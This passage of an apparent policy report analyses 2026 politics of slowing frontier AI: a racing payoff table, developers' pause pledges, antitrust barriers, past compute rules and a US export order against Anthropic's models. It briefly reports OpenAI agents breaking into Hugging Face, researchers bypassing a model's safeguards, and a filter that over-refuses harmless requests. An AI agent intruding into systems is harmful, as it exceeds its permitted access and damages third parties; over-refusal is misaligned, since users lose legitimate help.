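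Universities are in much the same position but have less money. A 10^26 threshold would not affect them, but a chip freeze would raise the rent on machines they already struggle to afford. Under the MIRI agreement, a department over the 16-chip limit would have to move its chips into a monitored facility, though it could still do small runs without permission.

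## Why AI companies ask for limits they will not adopt alone

During 2026 the heads of several frontier developers said publicly that AI was advancing too fast, while their companies went on training and selling new models. A company can sincerely want the whole industry to slow down and still keep going itself, because slowing down alone would lose it customers and would do little for safety if its rivals carried on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

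### The race as a payoff table

Suppose two equally strong companies each decide whether to race or slow down for a year. In this invented example, each makes a profit of $8 billion if both slow down. If both race, each makes $6 billion, because they spend more on training and undercut each other's prices. If only one races, it takes customers from the other and makes $12 billion, while the other makes $2 billion.

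| This company | Its rival | Profit | Profit less expected accident cost | Profit less a penalty of 5 for racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slows | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Races | Slows | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| Slows | Races | 2 | −3 | 2 |
| Races | Races | 6 | −1 | 1 |

If its rival slows down, a company earns 12 by racing and 8 by slowing down. If its rival races, it earns 6 by racing and 2 by slowing down. Companies that care only about profit will therefore both race and earn 6 each, though they would earn 8 each if both slowed down. Promises to slow down don't help, because a company that believes its rival's promise still earns 4 more by breaking its own.

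The payoffs change if racing could cause an accident that would cost each company $50 billion, whichever of them caused it, through lawsuits, lost customers or a government shutdown. If the chance of an accident is 10% when one company races, 14% when both do and zero when neither does, the expected cost to each is $5 billion with one racer and $7 billion with two. Racing against a rival that slows down then earns $7 billion, less than the $8 billion from slowing down too, so neither company would want to break a mutual halt. But if its rival races, a company still does better by racing, because it loses $1 billion instead of $3 billion.

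Each company's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. If *p* is the chance that the rival slows, slowing earns 8*p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average and racing earns 7*p* − (1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is two-thirds. A company that thinks the chance is lower will race, even though it fears the accident and would slow if it knew the rival would.

This result assumes the second racer adds little danger. If the chance of an accident rose to 20% with two racers, each company would do better to slow down whatever its rival did. A company has least reason to stop when it believes someone else will cause the accident anyway. The table also leaves out the public's losses, so the companies would race in many cases where everyone else would want them to stop.

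The last column shows the effect of a binding rule, ignoring accidents. With a $5 billion penalty for racing, slowing pays better whatever the rival does, so neither company needs to trust the other. The expected penalty has to exceed $4 billion, so if inspectors caught half of all violations, the fine would have to exceed $8 billion. The minimum fine in the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill is $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. The bill's ban on releasing an untested model would be a much stronger deterrent.

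If a rule bound only one of the two companies and the other kept racing, the bound company's profit would fall from 6 to 2. American developers that ask for regulation therefore want it to cover all their American rivals, and they worry about Chinese ones.

### What Anthropic asked for, promised and did

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

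In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). It added that a pause by one company would only change which company was in front. This conditional offer did not commit Anthropic to anything until someone built a way to check what the other developers were doing.

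That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for more immediate measures in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposed compulsory testing by qualified third parties for models above a compute threshold, and government power to block the release of models that posed unacceptable risks. He compared this to aircraft regulation. He thought stricter measures might become necessary "perhaps relatively soon" but did not yet ask for them.

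Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" followed on 12 September. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists its three steps: companies would admit outside evaluators, democratic governments and the industry would jointly regulate the pace of AI, and the United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Amodei argued that gaining a year or two before models reached critical levels could substantially reduce the risks, according to Acessa's *Altman e Musk endossam fala de CEO da Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic committed only to the first step, giving evaluators access similar to an employee's. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the companies are letting evaluators in but withholding some of the promised access, partly to protect intellectual property.

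Anthropic also stopped some of its own work. It wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that in August it paused its riskier reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for several weeks. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and that Anthropic would extend the delay if its security and alignment work was not good enough by January.

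In the same announcement, Amodei asked for a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own. Diario TI reports that Amodei called the company's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when training begins. Anthropic also kept releasing models, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more frontier models on 9 November. The delay is probably real, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Six weeks is also not trivial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according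 to remarks by Amodei reported in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

### OpenAI, the employees and the other companies

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political means needed to slow AI development deliberately, but did not ask for a slowdown to begin, The Next Web reports in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to a copy of the list saved that day by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies, according to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, which makes the letter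 weaker evidence of employees pressing their employer than it first appears.

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). When Amodei's essay appeared three days later, Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. He also said that OpenAI would delay its stock market flotation until 2027, citing safety concerns (KNBA, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, 2026). He qualified what he had agreed to on 14 September, writing that "pacing" did not mean stopping and that companies should start without waiting for legislation (The Free Press Journal, *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*). He wanted the government's help mainly with international coordination.

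OpenAI's own pauses followed security failures. It paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July (Kahn, 2026). In September, after further breaches, it stopped training and testing its most capable models. At the end of November it was unclear whether this second pause had ended, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since argued for common standards by pointing to the competitive disadvantage that pause caused.

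OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed such a standard on 22 November. Developers would agree not to pass certain levels of capability until they could monitor and understand their models better. They would measure these levels partly by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is when it predicts the next piece of text. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Pachocki specified neither a first limit nor a date. According to Webtekno, he also acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some of the improvement from letting a model reason at length. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November, but their post proposed no means of enforcing it and did not mention government intervention.

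The other companies have promised less. Elon Musk replied to the September essay that "Dario is right" but gave no details. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed a variation of the proposal within hours, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). According to Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026), Anthropic was still the only company with a written commitment to admit outside evaluators two days later, though OpenAI had promised to match it. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

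Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not endorse the slowdown. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*, he argued that companies already have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour because consumers won't buy a dangerous product. That argument applies much better to harm to customers than to harm to other people, such as the owners of a hacked website.

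Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, sounded more worried in an essay on 22 November. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that he warned against a "handover" of society to AI and said the whole industry would probably have to leave its "default path". He asked the government for nothing specific and did not say what Meta would change, though he pointed out that the company had already delayed its Muse model for months. He also said Zuckerberg had called on all developers to use the vast majority of their compute to serve customers instead of having AI improve itself.

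### Powers to stop a model, but no compute cap

None of these statements endorses a compute cap. Zuckerberg's call to devote most compute to customers comes closest. It resembles the AI Futures Project's proposal for fixed shares of compute, but he gave no percentage, and Wang's account does not mention auditors or a law.

Amodei explicitly rejected compute caps in November. He wants a qualified agency to set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of any model that crosses one without matching improvements in safety, but he did not propose values for the thresholds. According to thezvi, he also considers a full halt "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first.

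His plan still comes close to licensing, because the regulator could stop a company from training a model, using it internally or releasing it. The main difference is that the Sanders–Casar charter makes a company wait for approval, so an understaffed agency halts development, whereas a power to block lets development continue until the agency acts. Companies therefore have a strong reason to prefer a power to block, even if the regulator has the same tests and staff under both designs.

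A capability threshold also suits companies that have already ordered their chips. Anthropic, for example, could still receive the computing power it has committed to buy and use it to serve customers. But a capability threshold is harder for a regulator to enforce than a limit on chips, because inspectors can count chips from outside but need the developer's cooperation to measure what a model can do.

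### Why competitors cannot simply agree

Two companies could in principle write the table's penalty into a contract with each other, but American antitrust law makes that risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn some kinds outright, notably pacts between competitors to limit output. Felstead argues that a court could treat a joint pause as such a pact. In the table, mutual slowing raises each company's profit from 6 to 8 even when there is no accident to avoid, as a cartel would.

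Safety may not be an adequate defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more receptive to an argument based on catastrophic AI risk, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

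Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett describe four versions of a joint pause in *Coordinated Pausing*. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, formally agree among themselves to pause, each accept the verdicts of a shared auditor, or obey a law. The voluntary version carries little legal risk but gives a company no assurance that its rivals will pause too. The formal agreement provides that assurance through commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, but those features would also help a plaintiff prove the agreement existed.

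Several former antitrust officials think the companies exaggerate the antitrust problem. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. A 2014 federal policy statement already reassures companies that share technical information about cyber threats. But Mondaq notes that the statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or release dates, which are the agreements a slowdown would need.

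Amodei asked in September for a narrow antitrust waiver covering certain safety conversations. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. But OpenAI had recently asked lawmakers whether a coordinated pause would break antitrust law, Infobae reports, citing Wired.

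Even if a friendly administration promised not to sue, state attorneys general could still bring antitrust cases. A statute requiring companies to stop would largely solve the problem, because a company that obeys it is not conspiring with its competitors. Companies that want a joint slowdown therefore have a practical reason to ask Congress for a statute, though Felstead considers this the least likely solution in the near term.

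### Fear, rivalry and expected laws

David Sacks, who now co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, thinks the requests are a commercial tactic. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", and he later called the waiver request a pretext for a cartel. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged that Amodei and his colleagues "aren't faking it". The companies may also expect regulation anyway and want to influence it early. Asking for rules while continuing to race fits all of these explanations, so the details of the requests are better evidence of motive.

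A company that wanted to hold back smaller rivals would favour rules that were expensive for newcomers. Amodei's November plan would apply only to frontier companies, and its waiting period would most affect those with the most capable models. This counts against rivalry as an explanation within the United States. Rivalry is a more plausible explanation for his proposals on China, which include tighter chip controls and limits on its remote use of data centres. He defends these on security grounds, but they would hold back Chinese competitors whatever his motive.

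The timing partly supports the idea that companies are preparing for regulation. Pachocki, Altman and Amodei all published proposals in the month Democrats won control of Congress. But Anthropic had offered its conditional pause in June, before both the election and the Hugging Face attack. A company that only wanted a manageable law would probably also seek protection from state rules and lawsuits. Anthropic's June framework asked for "surgical" limits on state regulation, according to the company's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, but by November Amodei wanted states to be free to go further in most areas and opposed any weakening of liability.

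Sincere fear is the best explanation for Anthropic's requests, though commercial motives may also play a part. OpenAI's motives are less clear. Its pauses were costly, but they followed failures that would have put any company under pressure to stop, and its November proposal did not specify how limits would be enforced. There is too little detail to judge the motives of Google, SpaceXAI and Meta.

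The companies' lobbying on a particular bill would be better evidence, especially if they tried to weaken in private what they had supported in public. Outside evaluators could also record when training runs start and stop. The strongest evidence would be a company accepting a binding limit while it was ahead and no new law seemed likely. A company motivated mainly by fear might still defend a compute rule after the politics changed, while one that had only been preparing for regulation would have little reason to.

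## What past fights over compute rules show

Since 2023, governments in Washington, California, New York and Brussels have written rules for large AI models, chips or computing clusters. Most of the rules called for companies to provide information. A few would have let officials stop a model's release or limit how many chips a country could buy. There are only about a dozen cases, but they show how much of each rule remained after the companies it would burden objected.

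### Reporting rules in Washington and Brussels

President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set the first American compute threshold. A company using more than 10^26 operations to train a model had to tell the Commerce Department about the training run, its protection of the model's weights and the results of its safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents demand information from industry.

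The duty placed little burden on developers. Even GPT-4 was well below the threshold, so no company had to change or delay a product. Republicans and some technology investors still objected that a law about wartime production was a poor basis for overseeing AI, and nobody with much power had a strong reason to defend the duty. The Republican platform of 2024 promised to repeal the order, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. His administration called the requirement overly burdensome (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent regulation four months earlier but never finished it, so revoking the order was enough to end the duty.

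The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. A developer above that level must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks, keep it secure and report incidents. It can argue that its model is less dangerous than the figure implies. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments tried and failed to replace these duties with codes of conduct, partly to protect two European start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The few models then thought to exceed the threshold were American, so most of the immediate cost fell on foreign companies. The duties have applied since August 2025.

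### What two governors removed

California's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would not have needed a licence, but they would have had to write a safety plan, hire auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and the state's attorney general could have sued them.

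Google, Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, dropped a planned state agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. The legislature then passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, after what Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* describes as intense pressure from the industry and prominent Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi.

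When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he criticised its size threshold because smaller models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 training operations, so the threshold probably did not decide the veto. SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It does not require audits or a shutdown capability, does not bar the release of dangerous models, and caps fines at $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the law, which took effect in January 2026.

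New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way after the legislature passed it. The version that passed in June 2025, with strong majorities from both parties, barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The amended act drops the bar on release and cuts the highest fine to $3 million. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and creates a state office to oversee developers. It takes effect in January 2027.

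In both states, the legislature was willing to regulate AI more strictly than the governor was. Both governors accepted disclosure requirements but rejected provisions that could keep a product off the market.

### A Senate bill that never got a hearing

The U.S. Senate bill S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, came much closer to licensing. Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced it in December 2024 with another Republican, two Democrats and an independent. A developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have had to evaluate it and send the results to a new office in the Commerce Department. The office would have had up to 90 days to review them, and could have prohibited the model's release if the developer had not done enough to reduce chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. Anyone who knowingly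 released a prohibited model could have been sent to prison for up to ten years.

The bill would also have required the office to explain any refusal and give priority to a second review, and it would have let the developer appeal to the Commerce Secretary. It didn't expressly make developers wait while the office decided, so it was closer to the power to block that Amodei wants than to the Sanders–Casar charter. Its reporting requirement for data centers would have started at 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, which would have exempted almost every university and start-up.

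Opponents hardly had time to fight the bill, because its sponsors introduced it about two weeks before that Congress ended. Romney was also retiring, and the bill expired in committee. Its failure is weak evidence of how senators would have voted, but the bill shows that a power to block models could attract sponsors from both parties before any major AI accident.

### Limits on chip exports

The AI Diffusion Rule, which Biden's Commerce Department issued a week before he left office in January 2025, was the clearest attempt to limit the quantity of AI chips countries could buy. Close allies could have bought them freely. About 120 other countries would each have had a basic limit of roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027, with exceptions for approved companies and small orders. At the working speed assumed earlier, that many chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in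 about two months. The cap would therefore have restricted a country's data center business more than its ability to train one large model.

Nvidia, Oracle and governments that faced a cap, such as Poland's, attacked the rule. They had four months to lobby a new administration before companies had to comply. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule. It said the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

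Trump has changed course more often on chips for China. In April 2025 his administration required Nvidia to get a licence to sell the H20, a chip designed to stay within earlier export limits, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. In July, after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to grant the licences, and in August it arranged to take 15% of the revenue. In December Trump agreed to allow sales of the much more powerful H200 for a 25% share. A Commerce Department rule in January 2026 then allowed case-by-case licences and limited Chinese customers to half the volume sold to American ones.

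The H200 rule kept both a licence requirement and a quantity limit, but in a form that Nvidia could accept. The limit rises with Nvidia's American sales, and the government earns money when it approves a licence.

### The 99–1 vote

In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws, which would have threatened the state rules that used compute thresholds. In May the House passed, by a single vote, a large budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium. Under the Senate version, a state that accepted part of a new $500 million broadband fund would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws or risk its share of $42.5 billion in existing grants.

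Andreessen Horowitz and Meta pushed hardest for the moratorium, according to Obsolete. Forty state attorneys general, more than 140 civil society groups and dozens of Republican officials opposed it. Some cared about states' rights, while others wanted to protect laws on child safety or sexual deepfakes. Senate negotiators shortened the moratorium to five years and added exemptions, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it.

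The margin overstates opposition to the moratorium, because senators who had backed it had little reason to vote for it once it was certain to lose. The vote is also almost no evidence of support for limits on compute. Many of those 99 senators wanted to keep laws against deepfakes and have never supported a licence for frontier models. The industry could stop or weaken individual state bills, but it couldn't get Congress to block state laws without replacing them with a national one.

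The attempt may even have helped the RAISE Act. A political consultant told Obsolete that the attempt had made it harder for national Democrats to side with the industry against state bills, as Pelosi had done over SB 1047.

### The order to Anthropic

In June 2026 the administration used export law to stop Anthropic from offering its two newest models. The order had no compute threshold, but it came closer to licensing a frontier model than any of the American rules above.

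Officials had been worried since April, when Anthropic showed that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House drafted an executive order under which companies would voluntarily show new models to the government. Fortune (2026) reported in May, citing Politico, that Sacks had told Trump he feared the scheme would become a licensing regime in practice. Trump signed the order on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says at the start that the administration refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". It invites companies to give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. A clause quoted by the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, states that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

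A week later Anthropic released two versions of one new model. The public version, Fable 5, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive took the company's concerns to the Treasury Secretary, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026).

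On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either model, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. They were off by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, which argues that export controls need a physical chokepoint and that software lacks one. That objection is weaker for Fable, because Anthropic ran the model itself and could withdraw it within hours.

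### The legal authority

The order was an "is informed" letter. Regulations based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 let the Commerce Department use these letters to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented, and Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for this use of export law.

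Lawyers doubted that the law went that far. The regulations can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable receives only its answers, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a question does not release the model's technology. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to technology doesn't count as a release.

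The government could reply that a rival can copy many of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training its own model on a large number of the first model's answers. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the regulations don't treat showing the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The letter also had odd citations, including one to a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, although the order covered people from every country.

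Rozenshtein (2026) called the legal basis plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, but he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter. He pointed out that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export law to the remote use of American technology. Its members evidently thought existing law did not cover this. A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, arguing in part that the models were informational material protected from such controls.

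### How the controls ended

Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reason for it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the bypass had exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could find. It still supported Amodei's proposal for a power to block unsafe models, but said the order had not followed a fair and transparent process set out in law. Sacks said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and that the company had refused.

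Anthropic later tested the one attack that the Amazon report had demonstrated. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried could reproduce the attack, including the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. The government's motives were also open to question, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right.

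The two sides settled by negotiation. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless requests from programmers more often. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 approved organisations. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and customers got Fable back the next day.

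In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on the release of future models, according to a letter from Lutnick reported in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). It also offered government testers earlier access, staff and computing power. The requirement for prior permission lasted less than three weeks, but the arrangement for disclosure to the government continued.

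### OpenAI's approved customers

OpenAI received a request rather than an order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 Sol, then its strongest model, to about 20 partners. Washington had approved those partners, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reports that Altman had told staff officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". After OpenAI shared its plans, Lutnick called to warn the company not to proceed until more agencies had agreed.

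OpenAI said it was cooperating because this was the quickest route to a wide release, but that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reports that Altman supported extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". The restricted launch lasted 13 days. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, after more tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

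The White House denied that OpenAI had needed approval. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That was probably right legally, since nobody has identified an order that bound OpenAI, but OpenAI had just seen the government force its main competitor's best model off the market. A week earlier, Lutnick had said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

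A senior AI executive, speaking anonymously to Politico, called the result "a de facto European-style licensing regime", The Next Web reports. Both episodes can fairly be called de facto licensing, but "European-style" is inaccurate because the EU's AI Act doesn't require developers of large models to get permission before each release. The Act also sets out developers' duties in advance, which is what the executives said they lacked. A trade group for leading AI companies began asking for a formal process, though an adviser to several developers told Politico that companies were afraid to press the White House too hard.

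The restrictions ended too soon to justify calling them "an almost complete moratorium on new releases", as Saif Khan, a Commerce Department official under Biden, did. Developers waited less time than S. 5616 would have allowed for a single review, but they had no published standard, deadline or right of appeal.

On 3 August the administration announced that it had finished the voluntary framework that Trump's June order called for. Fortune (2026) reported the next day that the administration had not disclosed the framework's contents, although Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had seen a draft. Five Democratic senators wrote to complain about the administration's "unpredictable approach".

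### Which rules lasted

| Rule | Main requirement | Who would pay | Main opponents | Outcome | Time in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting duty, 2023 | Report runs above 10^26 FLOP | Developers and cluster owners | Republicans, some investors | Trump revoked it | Under 15 months |
| EU AI Act | Notify, test and report above 10^25 FLOP | Mostly American developers at first | France, Germany, Italy, start-ups | Enacted | Since August 2025 |
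| SB 1047 | Audits, shutdown, liability | Large developers | Most large developers, investors, Pelosi | Newsom vetoed it | None |
| SB 53 | Publish safety plans, report incidents | Large developers | Technology trade groups | Enacted | Since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act as passed | Safety plans, bar on dangerous releases | Large developers | Technology investors and trade groups | Hochul had it rewritten | None |
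| RAISE Act as amended | Safety plans, incident reports | Large developers | The same groups, less strongly | Enacted | From January 2027 |
| S. 5616 | Review, with power to block release | Developers | Little organised opposition | Expired in committee | None |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Chip caps by country | Nvidia, cloud companies, foreign buyers | The same, and capped countries | Trump's officials withdrew it | Four months, before compliance began |
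| H20 restriction | Licence for sales to China | Nvidia and Chinese buyers | Nvidia | Trump allowed sales | Three months |
| H200 rule | Licence and volume limit | Nvidia and Chinese buyers | Members of Congress who wanted a ban | Adopted | From January 2026 |
| Moratorium on state laws | States stop enforcing AI laws | States | State officials, civil society groups | Senate removed it, 99–1 | None |
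| Order on Fable and Mythos | Licence for foreign users | Anthropic and its customers | Anthropic | Lifted after talks | 18 days |
| GPT-5.6 launch | Government-approved customers | OpenAI and its customers | OpenAI, mildly | Public release | 13 days |

On a simple reading, disclosure rules have survived, while requirements for prior permission and limits on quantity have failed. Three of the four disclosure rules are still law. The Diffusion Rule's caps never took effect, S. 5616 never got a vote, and the two restrictions of June 2026 each lasted less than three weeks.

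SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act failed even though they required neither prior permission nor a limit on computing. The governors rejected a broader group of provisions, those that could delay a product, keep it off the market or make its developer liable for harm. Prior permission has also lasted in one important case. Companies have needed licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Trump kept that requirement, though he changed how readily the government grants the licences. Both parties distrust China, and Chinese buyers have no representation in Congress.

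A rule's legal form explains its survival better than its content does. All three statutes in the table remain law. The reporting duty, the Diffusion Rule, the H20 restriction and both interventions in June 2026 rested on executive power, and the executive ended each of them. Biden's reporting duty is the most useful test because it required only disclosure and still ended when the presidency changed hands.

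No past case involved a statute that required permission to train or release a model. Such a law would be hard to pass, judging by what happened to SB 1047 and the RAISE Act. If it did pass, it would probably be harder to undo than an executive order, because repealing it would require another act of Congress. But it could still stop limiting anything if officials approved every application, which is roughly how the limits on Nvidia's sales to China loosened in 2025.

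The table contains fewer independent cases than it seems to. One administration ended five of the rules, so those outcomes partly reflect one president's preferences. New York copied much of SB 53. The EU's legislature has neither a filibuster nor a presidential veto, and its members had less reason to protect American companies.

Drafters also removed the strongest provisions of several bills before a vote. Nobody knows whether California's legislature would have accepted SB 1047 with its original agency, or how S. 5616 would have done if it had been introduced at the start of a Congress. Politics have also changed since Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Most large developers opposed that bill, but by autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for binding national rules, and Democrats had won control of Congress.

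The surviving statutes are also very new. At the end of November 2026, 14 months had passed since Newsom signed SB 53. Biden's reporting duty lasted three weeks longer than that and ended when a new president took office. Newsom's own term ends in January 2027.

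## Bans on new data centers as a route to a compute limit

AI chips need buildings that can power and cool them. A government can therefore limit how many chips companies run by stopping them from building new data centers or drawing more electricity at existing ones, even if the law doesn't mention AI models. Inspectors can also spot new construction from the road.

A ban on new data centers attracts people who would never campaign for limits on computing power. Residents near proposed sites worry about their electricity bills, water, noise, air pollution and land. They each have a lot at stake, unlike the scattered beneficiaries of most compute rules, and they can fill a county meeting. About six in ten Americans, including most Republicans, support limiting the number of new data centers, according to the Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final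 Votes* (2026). State legislators have responded, and Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, counted almost 400 new bills on data centers in the year to August. Only about 11% of the bills in the 2026 sessions offered incentives to build, down from 32% in his previous count.

### What S. 4214 would forbid

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a national ban on 25 March 2026. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214, U.S. Senate, 2026) would prohibit building or upgrading AI data centers. The ban would start on the day of enactment and stop work already under way.

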